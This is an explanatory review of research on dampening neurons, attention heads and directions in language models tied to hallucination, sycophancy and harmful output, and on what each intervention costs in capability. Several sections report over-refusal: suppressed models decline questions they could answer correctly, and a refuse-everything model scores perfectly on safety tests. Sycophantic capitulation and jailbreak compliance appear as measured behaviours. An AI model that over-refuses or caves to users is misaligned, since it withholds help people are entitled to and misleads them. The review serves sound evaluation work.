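# What It Costs to Suppress the Parts of a Language Model Linked to Hallucination, Sycophancy and Harmful Output

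## What does it mean to suppress a component, and how is the cost measured?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by computing which token is likely to come next. These models sometimes state invented facts (hallucination), give in to users who are wrong (sycophancy), or produce abusive or dangerous text. Researchers have found parts inside the models whose activity goes along with each of these failures. They can turn such a part down while the model runs, without retraining it, and this often makes the failure rarer. But the part may also contribute to other abilities, in which case turning it down has a capability cost, meaning that the model loses some knowledge or fluency or becomes less likely to help.

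### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it up the stack. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model that turns up in many of the experiments, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Each layer adds something to the vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of models, write the update of one layer in two steps:

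x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Because the stream is a sum, one can remove a single part's contribution and leave the others in place, at least within that layer. Later layers read the altered sum, so their outputs change too.

Attention heads carry out the first step. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 of them in each layer. A head compares the current token with the earlier ones, takes a weighted mixture of information from them, and adds it to the current token's stream. The feed-forward step processes each token separately, using units called neurons. A neuron computes a number, its activation z, which is large when the stream contains the pattern the neuron responds to. It then adds z times a fixed output vector w to the stream.

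A direction is any fixed vector v in the space of the residual stream. If v has length 1 and h is the stream at some token, the dot product h·v is how far h extends along v. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions, which may not match the output vector of any single neuron. Zhang and colleagues give the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them nearly perpendicular directions, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a sparse autoencoder feature and has its own activation at each token.

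### Four interventions

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token, and the rest of the model has written (2, 3) to it. One neuron, with activation z = 2 and output vector w = (1, 0), adds (2, 0), so the stream becomes h = (4, 3). Let v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, be a direction linked to sycophancy. The amount of v in the stream is the dot product of h and v, which is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8.

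| Intervention | Rule | Resulting h | Amount along v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Zeroing the neuron | z becomes 0 | (2, 3) | 3.6 |
| Scaling the neuron, α = 0.5 | z becomes αz | (3, 3) | 4.2 |
| Subtracting the direction, α = −2 | h becomes h + αv | (2.8, 1.4) | 2.8 |
| Projecting the direction out | h becomes h − (h·v)v | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |

Zeroing, the usual form of ablation, is scaling with α = 0. Zeroing and scaling can also be applied to the output of an attention head or the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature. Some researchers instead replace the activation with its average, because zero may be an abnormal value for a part that is always somewhat active. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of the models that score answers during training, found that averaging gave more variable results than zeroing,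 and so used zeroing.

Adding or subtracting a vector is the simplest form of activation steering, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists both it and projection among the most frequently used protocols. Subtraction removes the same amount at every token, while projection removes exactly the amount present along v. If a token has only 1 unit along v, subtracting 2 units leaves −1, and the model continues from a state that points the opposite way along v. Projection avoids this, but it can still weaken abilities whose directions overlap with v. In the example, it cut the first number from 4 to 1.12, so an ability that relied on that number would lose most of its signal.

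### Finding the parts

The most common recipe for a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect activations on examples with the trait and on examples without it, average each set, and subtract:

v = mean of h with the trait − mean of h without it

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used five pairs of system prompts and put 20 questions to the model under every prompt. One prompt in each pair induced a trait such as sycophancy, and the other discouraged it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) paired two opposed answers to the same prompt, with 900 pairs for sycophancy, and took the difference at the position of the answer. The same subtraction can identify attention heads linked to a trait. *Steering at the Source* computed a difference vector for each head and scored the head by how much it contributed to the difference in the whole attention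 output. In layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, three heads stood out for every trait tested.

The other method is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the failure from the activations. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on correct and invented answers to trivia questions, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, usually fewer than one in a thousand, are the H-Neurons.

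A neuron can help predict hallucination without causing it. For example, a neuron might respond to obscure names. Models hallucinate more about obscure people, so a probe would give this neuron a high weight, yet silencing it would not stop the model from guessing and might only make it worse at telling people apart. When Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on randomly chosen neurons of Mistral 7B, it still detected hallucinated trivia answers 61.7% of the time on a balanced test, compared with 78.4% for a classifier trained on the selected neurons. They therefore treat prediction as correlation and intervene on the neurons to test for causation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports a similar gap for directions. Across 50 behaviours, it found no meaningful relationship between how widely a vector separated positive from negative examples and how well it steered.

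So the evidence must come from changing the part and observing the output. Izawa and colleagues zeroed their high-scoring heads while prompting the model to show the trait, and the trait score dropped sharply. Zeroing random heads produced no such drop.

### What the capability measures can detect

To measure knowledge, most studies use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, or TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers in the model's own words. A model that has started declining to answer questions loses points on TriviaQA even if its knowledge is intact. This change may not show up at all in MMLU scores, because the usual scoring only compares the offered options.

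MMLU scores can also fail to show an intervention's effect. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) added their steering vector only at the last token position. The model answers an MMLU question in a single pass, so the vector was applied only once per question, and accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. When they added the vector at all positions, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They switched to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work through in writing, so that the vector would act at every step. A flat MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that an intervention is harmless unless we know where it was applied.

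Perplexity is the standard measure of fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text, so predictable text scores low, and a low score is meant to indicate fluency. Researchers compute it in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can have the altered model predict ordinary human text, which reveals damage to its general command of language. Or they can have the altered model write text and an unaltered model score it, but then repetitive text can score well because loops are very easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used the second method across 48 combinations of model and method, and found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency as judged by another model. One altered model had repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are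 a carrot" over and over. The share of distinct words in a text, a crude statistic, correlated with judged fluency at 0.81.

Judged coherence avoids that problem by having a strong model read the text and rate how clear and sensible it is. These ratings are decent but uneven. Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 texts themselves and compared their scores with the judge's, using a kappa coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for whether the text followed its instruction, where the judge gave higher scores than they did. The ratings also depend on the rubric. Izawa and colleagues use a coherence scale from 0 to 100 that counts the absence of hallucinations as part of coherence. An intervention that reduces hallucination can therefore raise the coherence score even if it makes the text less clear.

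IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. It needs no judge, but its scores can stay high after other abilities have failed. Izawa and colleagues saw coherence collapse at steering strengths that had barely changed IFEval scores. Helpfulness is harder to measure. One measure is the win rate, the share of requests on which a judge prefers the altered model's answer to the original's. Another is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Over-refusal is probably the first thing to check for interventions against harmful output, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the usual safety tests.

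A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within 3 percentage points, then ran tests that hadn't been used to choose them. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% and GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points. The GSM8K average is rough, because the test used only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest suite so far, with 15 metrics that include fluency, MMLU, IFEval and false refusals.

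### What a cost figure needs beside it

A two-point drop in MMLU score is nearly meaningless by itself, because the intervention may have barely affected the failure it targeted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends measuring the effect on the target across a range of intervention strengths, the effect on behaviours that should stay the same, and the general loss of capability.

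The coefficient α is no substitute for the amount of suppression. In the models that Bhandari and Wade steered, the typical length of the residual stream at the chosen layer ran from 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B to 403 in Gemma 2 9B. Adding 5 units of a direction is a shove of more than half the stream's length in the one and about 1% in the other. Their remedy is to compare at matched effect. For each model they find the strength α* at which the behaviour has moved a set fraction of the way to its extreme, normally half, and define

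cost = capability(0) − capability(α*)

This is the cost at equal suppression, when the behaviour is a failure and the movement is downward.

Matching can also go wrong, as Bhandari and Wade found when they steered the length of models' reasoning. Strong steering made models either run on to the length limit or output nothing, and the matching rule counted these failures as a large effect. The measured loss in GSM8K accuracy averaged 0.08 where replies near the matching point still ended properly, and 0.53 where 30% or more of them failed. The same could easily happen with hallucination, since a model that returns empty text never invents a fact. Studies therefore need to report broken outputs separately from improved ones.

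A random control repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen components, which separates the effect of how many components are removed from the effect of which ones. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a handful of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, random removal had to approach 10% of all neurons before accuracy on all four benchmarks reached zero. A suppression method that happened to remove a few keystone neurons would severely damage the model for reasons unrelated to the failure it targets. The control also needs more than one random draw. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that the damage from removing six random layers varied widely because some draws included critical early layers.

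For directions, the control is a random vector of the same length, but this can also change the model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. For a stricter control, researchers shuffle the labels of the examples before taking the difference in means. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found that this kind of control often retains part of the real direction. A quarter of their sign-randomised vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with it, meaning that they pointed largely the same way. Fully random vectors have the opposite weakness, since they are almost perpendicular to the direction under study and are therefore an easy comparison. Raj used both, plus random vectors tuned to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. The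 real directions moved the behaviour score by 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while all three controls had effects near zero. This shows that the behavioural effect is specific to the real directions, but to learn whether the cost is too, researchers have to run the capability tests on the controls as well.

The range of strengths matters because capability loss and suppression do not rise in proportion. Raj's procedure finds the strongest effect available while limiting capability loss to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, fixes that setting, and checks it on fresh questions. With a 1-point limit, the best choice in 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction was not to steer at all, and only 9 of the other 24 held up on the fresh questions. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 held up, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 did. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures at 1 point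 probably reflect the cautious statistics more than real damage, but testing a single setting could still have led to almost any conclusion about the method.

### Method-caused and inherent cost

When interventions achieve equal suppression, we can ask where a cost comes from. It comes from the method if another intervention on the same model achieves the same suppression at a lower cost, and it is inherent if every intervention that works must incur it.

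Suppose two interventions each cut a model's invented answers from 40% to 20%, but the first lowers its TriviaQA score by 6 points and the second by 1. At least 5 of the 6 points are then due to the first method rather than to the reduction in invented answers. The remaining point may or may not be inherent to that reduction, since nobody has tried every possible intervention, and the smallest loss found so far is only an upper limit on the inherent loss. A single method with a smaller loss is enough to refute a claim that a given loss is inherent. Establishing such a claim requires an argument about how the model represents the failure and the ability, no matter how many methods have produced large losses.

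The methods also have to be compared on each measure separately. If the second method in the example preserved the trivia score but doubled the rate of refusals, it would have replaced one side effect with another, and whether it was better would depend on what the model is for.

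## What happens when hallucination-linked neurons are turned down?

Gao and colleagues found that turning down the H-Neurons made models less willing to go along with false premises, misleading passages, mistaken users and dangerous requests. Several other researchers have repeated or adapted the experiment, with different results. Later tests of factual accuracy have mostly found no benefit, except in a small-sample experiment on fake citations.

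### Finding the H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues first had each model answer trivia questions ten times, with some randomness in word choice. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, which screened out lucky guesses and occasional slips. Replies that named no answer, such as "I don't know", did not count as wrong. This gave them 1,000 questions of each kind. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then marked the tokens in each reply that contained the answer.

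They next measured how much each neuron contributed at those tokens. Activation alone is a poor guide, because a very active neuron may have a short output vector and so barely change the residual stream. Their measure, called CETT, divides the length of what the neuron writes by the length of what the whole feed-forward step writes:

CETT = ‖z w‖ / ‖f‖

Here z is the neuron's activation, w is its output vector, and f is the sum of z times w over all the neurons in the layer. If a neuron adds (2, 0) to the stream and the layer adds (3, 4), which has length 5, the neuron's CETT is 2/5 = 0.4. Real values are far smaller, since even the small model Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons in each layer. Because a length has no sign, CETT measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not its direction.

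For each reply, they averaged a neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each neuron's average by a learned weight θ, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Its target was 1 for the answer tokens of wrong replies and 0 for everything else, including the remaining tokens of those same replies. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the labels for right and wrong answers, but the text around it gives them this way round.) The extra zeros are there to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary grammar. Training minimised

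prediction error + λ × (sum of |θ| over all neurons)

The second term is the L1 penalty. It rises at the same rate however small a weight is, so a neuron that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weights. Those with positive weights are the H-Neurons. Gemma 3 4B has about 35 among its 348,160 feed-forward neurons, and Llama 3.1 8B has about nine among its 458,752.

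### The effect on over-compliance

Gao and colleagues suspected that the neurons drive a tendency broader than factual error, which they call over-compliance: satisfying a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model over-complies when it invents an answer, accepts a false premise or helps with a dangerous request. If the H-Neurons drive over-compliance, scaling them should change all of these behaviours together.

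They multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor α between 0 and 3, in six models from 4 to 70 billion parameters, and measured four compliance rates:

- FalseQA has questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers. The rate is the share that the model answers without correcting the premise.
- FaithEval supplies a passage containing made-up facts. The rate is the share of answers that follow the passage.
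- The sycophancy test has the user respond to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The rate is the share of right answers that the model then abandons for wrong ones.
- The jailbreak test has 390 forbidden questions, each inside a text designed to get past the model's safety training. The rate is the share of replies that GPT-4o judges harmful.

Compliance generally rose with α on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues don't give the unit, but they plot compliance in per cent against α, so it is probably percentage points per unit of α. If so, zeroing the neurons in one of the smaller models would lower compliance by around 3 points. This estimate is rough, because two thirds of the range they tested amplified the neurons and the curves were not always straight. In Gemma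 3 4B, the sycophancy rate first rose and then fell as α increased.

Gao and colleagues used random neurons only to compare detection accuracy, so their scaling experiment had no random control. Nguyen's personal blog post, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, adds one for Gemma 3 4B. Amplifying the 38 neurons raised FaithEval compliance by 6.3 percentage points, while scaling random neurons left it flat. The link to over-compliance is therefore probably real in this model, although 86% of the test questions had the same result at every scaling strength.

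Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough, and that better methods will have to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful. This is plausible, since going along with requests is most of what a helpful assistant does, but they publish no scores for knowledge, fluency or helpfulness with the neurons suppressed.

### Choosing neurons that look cheap to remove

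The choice of λ creates a problem for anyone who wants to estimate the cost from this work. If λ is too large, the classifier leaves out neurons that matter for hallucination. If it is too small, it brings in neurons that the model needs for ordinary language, and suppressing them damages the model. Gao and colleagues therefore tried a range of values and kept the one with the highest

detection accuracy + TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed

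Suppose one value of λ gives a set of neurons that detects hallucination with 82% accuracy and leaves the model with a TriviaQA score of 55% after suppression. Another gives 79% and 60%. The totals are 137 and 139, so the procedure picks the second set, even though it detects hallucination less accurately. This is a sensible way to build a usable tool, but it means that a small loss on TriviaQA partly results from the selection. A fair estimate of the loss needs a test that wasn't used to choose λ. Raj's held-out tests showed how much this can matter for steering.

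The rule also tends to favor neurons that predict hallucination but have little influence on the model's answers, which may be a more serious side effect. If suppressing a set of neurons has no effect, the TriviaQA score stays intact, so the set does well on the second term.

### When lower compliance is a loss

FaithEval has a different problem, which is that a lower score could mean either that the model has become more likely to reject false claims or that it has become worse at using the text it is given. Gao and colleagues' compliance rate on this test is accuracy against an answer key that contains the answer supported by the supplied passage. If the passage says that Marie Curie was a botanist, a model that answers "botanist" is compliant. But people do want a model to follow a document over its memory when the document is their own contract, or a news report more recent than the model's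 training data.

It could also mean that the model has stopped answering in the required format. At high amplification, Nguyen's copy of Gemma wrote out its answer in words instead of giving a letter. The program that extracted the letters scored these replies as non-compliant, so the model appeared to rely less on the false passages. When Nguyen matched the text of the replies to the options, use of the passages had gone up.

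The jailbreak test had a similar fault. Gao and colleagues cut replies off at 256 tokens, and with that limit Nguyen found that raising α increased the share of harmful replies by 6.2 percentage points. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the increase was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant. At low α the model often opened with a long disclaimer, so the harmful part came after the cut and was never judged. Raising α shortened the disclaimers and also increased the share of replies with highly actionable harmful content from 3.8% to 14.0%. According to Nguyen, this increase in severity came entirely from raising α above 1, while most of the increase in the number of harmful replies came between 0 and 1. Suppression might therefore prevent a few harmful replies without making the rest much milder.

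None of the four compliance rates includes cases where the model should have gone along with the user. A model that disregarded every passage and never changed its answers would therefore score very well on FaithEval and the sycophancy test, even though it would be frustrating to use.

### Three tests on factual answers

If the H-Neurons cause hallucination, zeroing them should make factual answers more accurate. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. Their version of the search selected nine neurons in Gemma and seven in MedGemma. They used 500 fresh questions for each condition and repeated the test with five random seeds. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

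| Accuracy | Unchanged | H-Neurons zeroed | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues found statistically significant differences between zeroing the H-Neurons and leaving them unchanged, which they take as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if the neurons controlled hallucination, zeroing them should raise accuracy and doubling them should lower it. In Gemma, both lowered it. Zeroing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from zeroing the H-Neurons. The significance tests compare zeroing the H-Neurons only with the unchanged model,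 not with zeroing random neurons, so it's unclear whether even the remaining 1.0 point in Gemma is specific to the H-Neurons.

Cavus and colleagues counted explicit refusals as wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the drop came from lost knowledge or greater caution. They ran no general capability test such as MMLU, and they name this as the most important gap to fill.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected neurons separately for six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and flaws in code. In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, they scaled the neurons by factors from 0 to 3 on 200 held-out questions per domain. Zeroing the neurons raised the hallucination rate in their own domain by 0.0019, or about two extra wrong answers per thousand (p = 0.316). Tripling them lowered it by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons also had essentially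 no effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are useful markers of hallucination but do not control it, at least when so few are changed. Their version of CETT leaves out the division by the layer's total output, so they may have picked somewhat different neurons than Gao and colleagues' formula would.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested steering on medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*, using four models and four datasets (16 pairs). They steered the activations in the single layer where a probe detected hallucination best, rather than zeroing neurons. They tried changing the highest-scoring neurons, pushing along a difference-in-means direction, and pushing along the direction in which the activations varied most. After correction for the number of tests, targeted steering had no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 pairs, and increasing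 the strength didn't help. Steering the selected neurons moved the models' output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.0002 to 0.0096).

Some of those 16 tests were unlikely to detect any effect. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on only 89 of 4,992 questions, which leaves about 18 cases in the fifth of the data that Vankadaru and colleagues held out. But the held-out part of a medical licensing dataset had about 2,000 questions, every model got hundreds of them wrong, and targeted steering still had no advantage.

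### Fake citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues report the clearest benefit in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026). They asked Qwen2.5 32B to list computer science papers from memory, then checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) against a publication database, with a web search for doubtful cases. For each field, they looked for neurons whose CETT predicted errors. A single search can pick neurons more or less arbitrarily, so they repeated it on 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons found in more than 60% of the searches. The table gives the accuracy of every field after zeroing each set of neurons.

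| Neurons zeroed | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.3% | 17.5% | 48.5% | 41.2% | 54.6% |
| Title (224) | 82.8% | 20.2% | 54.5% | 41.4% | 55.6% |
| Authors (78) | 69.1% | 23.7% | 45.4% | 43.3% | 58.8% |
| Year (129) | 77.8% | 23.2% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| Venue (51) | 73.2% | 20.6% | 40.2% | 35.1% | 52.6% |
| DOI (30) | 77.1% | 18.8% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 55.2% |
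| Random | 59.9% | 15.3% | 40.8% | 35.2% | 49.1% |

Zeroing the title neurons raised title accuracy by 6.5 percentage points without lowering accuracy on any other field. Zeroing the author neurons raised author accuracy by 6.2 points but lowered title accuracy by 7.2 points, which looks like a trade-off between two kinds of knowledge. Both results were better than the random control's, which lowered accuracy on every field and reduced title accuracy by 16.4 points.

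The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, though. Each condition had two citation styles, ten topics and five references per prompt, or about 100 references. A gain of 6.5 points is six or seven references, and the standard error of the difference between two such samples is nearly 6 points, even if we treat references from the same prompt as independent. Other results in the same experiment also suggest that the figures move easily. Zeroing the *year* neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as zeroing the author neurons did, and slightly lowered year accuracy. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same as zeroing the author neurons. The year result could just as easily be noise, but if it holds up, the loss of title accuracy comes from the method, because zeroing the year neurons raised author accuracy nearly as much without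 that loss.

The random control's results are puzzling too, because even 224 neurons are only about one in 8,000 of those in the model, whereas accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B vanished only when random removal approached one neuron in ten. Perhaps some of the five random draws included important neurons, or perhaps a slight disturbance is enough to make the model cite different papers. Chen and colleagues also give a single row of random results for sets of 30 to 224 neurons, so the control can't match every set in size. Their test of whether targeted zeroing beats random zeroing gave p = 0.062. It used four fields, leaving out one that was tied. With four pairs the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, so the test could not have met the usual 0.05 threshold however large the gains were.

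Amplifying the neurons gives better evidence that they matter. Multiplying each set by four lowered accuracy in its own field in all five cases. But amplifying the title neurons cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, as well as cutting title accuracy to almost zero, which looks more like a general breakdown than a specific rise in invented titles. Chen and colleagues checked that the output was still in the required data format but did not otherwise test fluency.

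### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of outcome. Gao and colleagues and Nguyen found effects on over-compliance, while the three follow-ups measured whether answers were right. Turning a neuron down may make a model less inclined to guess, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Gao and colleagues selected their neurons on questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, and it probably didn't know the answers to most of them. On those questions, suppression could at best turn a wrong answer into an admission of ignorance. Cavus and colleagues scored such admissions as errors, and five of Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains had a fixed set of options. These tests would have missed this kind of improvement, though suppression might also stop the model from answering some questions it could have got right. Accuracy can improve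 more easily on citations, because a model that has to name any five papers on a topic can choose papers it knows better.

The number of neurons is a weaker explanation. Cavus and colleagues zeroed nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B, while Gao and colleagues scaled about 35 in the same model. Using fewer neurons may have weakened the effect, but Llama 3.1 8B also has only about nine H-Neurons, and Gao and colleagues report that compliance generally rose with α across their models.

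Differences between domains can't explain the null results either, because zeroing neurons had no effect even in the domain where Vaddi and Vaddi had found them. The differences are large, though. Vaddi and Vaddi measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Classifiers averaged 0.783 when tested in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 when tested in another. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means that the pattern it had learned from wrong answers about code was usually stronger in right answers about morals than in wrong ones. Suppressing neurons from one domain could therefore do harm in another.

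Redundancy is a more plausible explanation. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry the same information, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, since they add little to the prediction. Which neuron it keeps depends partly on chance. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that shared only 45% to 69% of their combined neurons. Nguyen's top-ranked neuron disappeared from the classifier when he loosened the penalty.

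Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar result in the medical model BioMistral 7B, where selected neurons gave an AUROC of 0.808 and 500 random neurons from the same layer gave 0.807. Selection helped only when they used fewer than about 50 neurons, and the advantage was gone by 300. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects hallucination from neuron activity, offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Many of its top-ranked neurons are in the later layers, but adding those layers hardly improves detection.

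Suppose that 300 neurons push the model towards a guess, each by the same amount. A classifier may need only nine of them to detect the guess, but zeroing those nine leaves 97% of the push in place. So the L1 penalty is good for finding a short list of markers but poor for finding every neuron that needs suppressing. Redundancy doesn't fully explain the results, however, because it should also have prevented changes in over-compliance, and some still occurred. Vankadaru and colleagues also pushed along directions that involve a whole layer, which should get around redundancy within that layer, but had no reliable effect. Other layers may have compensated.

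Differences in sample size mostly weaken the case for the positive result. Vaddi and Vaddi had 3,600 combinations of question and model for each strength, so they would very likely have noticed an average change of several points. The confidence interval from the medical models allows an advantage of at most about 1 point over random neurons. The citation gains come from only about 100 references per condition. Taken together, the results probably mean that these neurons have a modest influence on whether a model goes along with what it is given, and little influence on whether it gets facts right. A proper test would scale the same neurons in the same model and record wrong answers, refusals and over-compliance together.

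### Why a null result leaves the cost unknown

If zeroing Vaddi and Vaddi's neurons changed neither MMLU accuracy nor the hallucination rate, it would be no better than leaving the model alone. The cost at equal suppression is measured at α*, the strength at which the failure has fallen by a set amount, such as half. If the hallucination rate barely moves at any strength from 0 to 3, there is no α*, and the cost is undefined.

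A small loss of ability at this point also doesn't tell us how much a working intervention would cause. If the signal is redundant, a real reduction in hallucination would require changing many more neurons, and some of them may also store facts or help with grammar. Removing the first nine of 300 neurons could do no harm even if removing the other 291 would do a lot. Gao and colleagues warn that small values of λ bring in neurons the model needs for ordinary language, which suggests that the loss would grow as more neurons are changed.

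Cavus and colleagues' intervention lowered accuracy without any sign of fewer hallucinations, so on the available evidence it is worse than no intervention. Suppression does seem to reduce over-compliance, but Gao and colleagues give no capability scores at the same setting, so it is unclear whether it also makes the model less capable.

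## Do more honest models answer fewer questions they could get right?

A model's hallucination rate can fall just because the model answers fewer questions. The user loses little if the model declines only questions it would have got wrong, but it may also decline questions it would have got right. The hallucination rate doesn't measure this over-refusal. Researchers who counted the lost answers have found losses ranging from under 1% of a model's right answers to about 90% of everything it had been answering.

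### Truthful but uninformative answers

An early experiment by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, showed the problem. They wanted to improve LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired each question with true and false answers, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained a probe on each head to tell true from false. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on held-out pairs, but many did no better than chance.

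They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, they took the difference in means between true and false answers as a direction θ of length 1, and measured the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it. While the model wrote, they changed the head's output a at every token:

a becomes a + ασθ

They chose K = 48 and α = 15, which shifted the heads' outputs by fifteen standard deviations, far outside their usual range.

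As the intervention strength α rose, the model replied "I have no comment" to more questions, an answer that TruthfulQA counts as truthful. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. This product first rose and then fell as α increased. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, the intervention raised truthfulness from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the product rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. The informative share implied by these figures fell from about 93% to 84%. The model's prediction error on ordinary web text also rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles its perplexity.

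LLaMA 7B's TriviaQA score even rose, from 89.6% to 91.1%. But Li and colleagues' version of the test only compared the probability of the right answer with that of a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so, like MMLU, it couldn't detect over-refusal. The TruthfulQA scores don't show whether "I have no comment" replaced a wrong answer or a right one.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

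Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) later looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they asked Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for sparse autoencoder features that were active for one group but not the other in all four categories. One feature they found responds to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responds to "Turquoise Submarine", which is not a Beatles song.

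Amplifying the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The model also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When Ferrando and colleagues instead removed the feature's direction from everything the model writes to the residual stream, refusals fell sharply. Amplifying the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer questions about.

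Amplifying the unknown-entity feature may make the model worse at recalling facts about an entity, as well as more inclined to decline to answer. Some later attention heads attend to the entity's name and move facts about it to the end of the prompt. Amplifying the feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for known entities.

Researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are suppressed and it answers "Basketball". For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, they stay active and the model responds with an apology instead of a sport. When the researchers activated the "known answer"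 features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

This circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, which is different from whether the model knows the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Its features for known names were weakly active, apparently enough to hold back the refusal. Strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer, which is an improvement. But suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes made the model unsure about basketball. Nearly the same intervention can therefore prevent an invented answer to one question and a correct answer to another.

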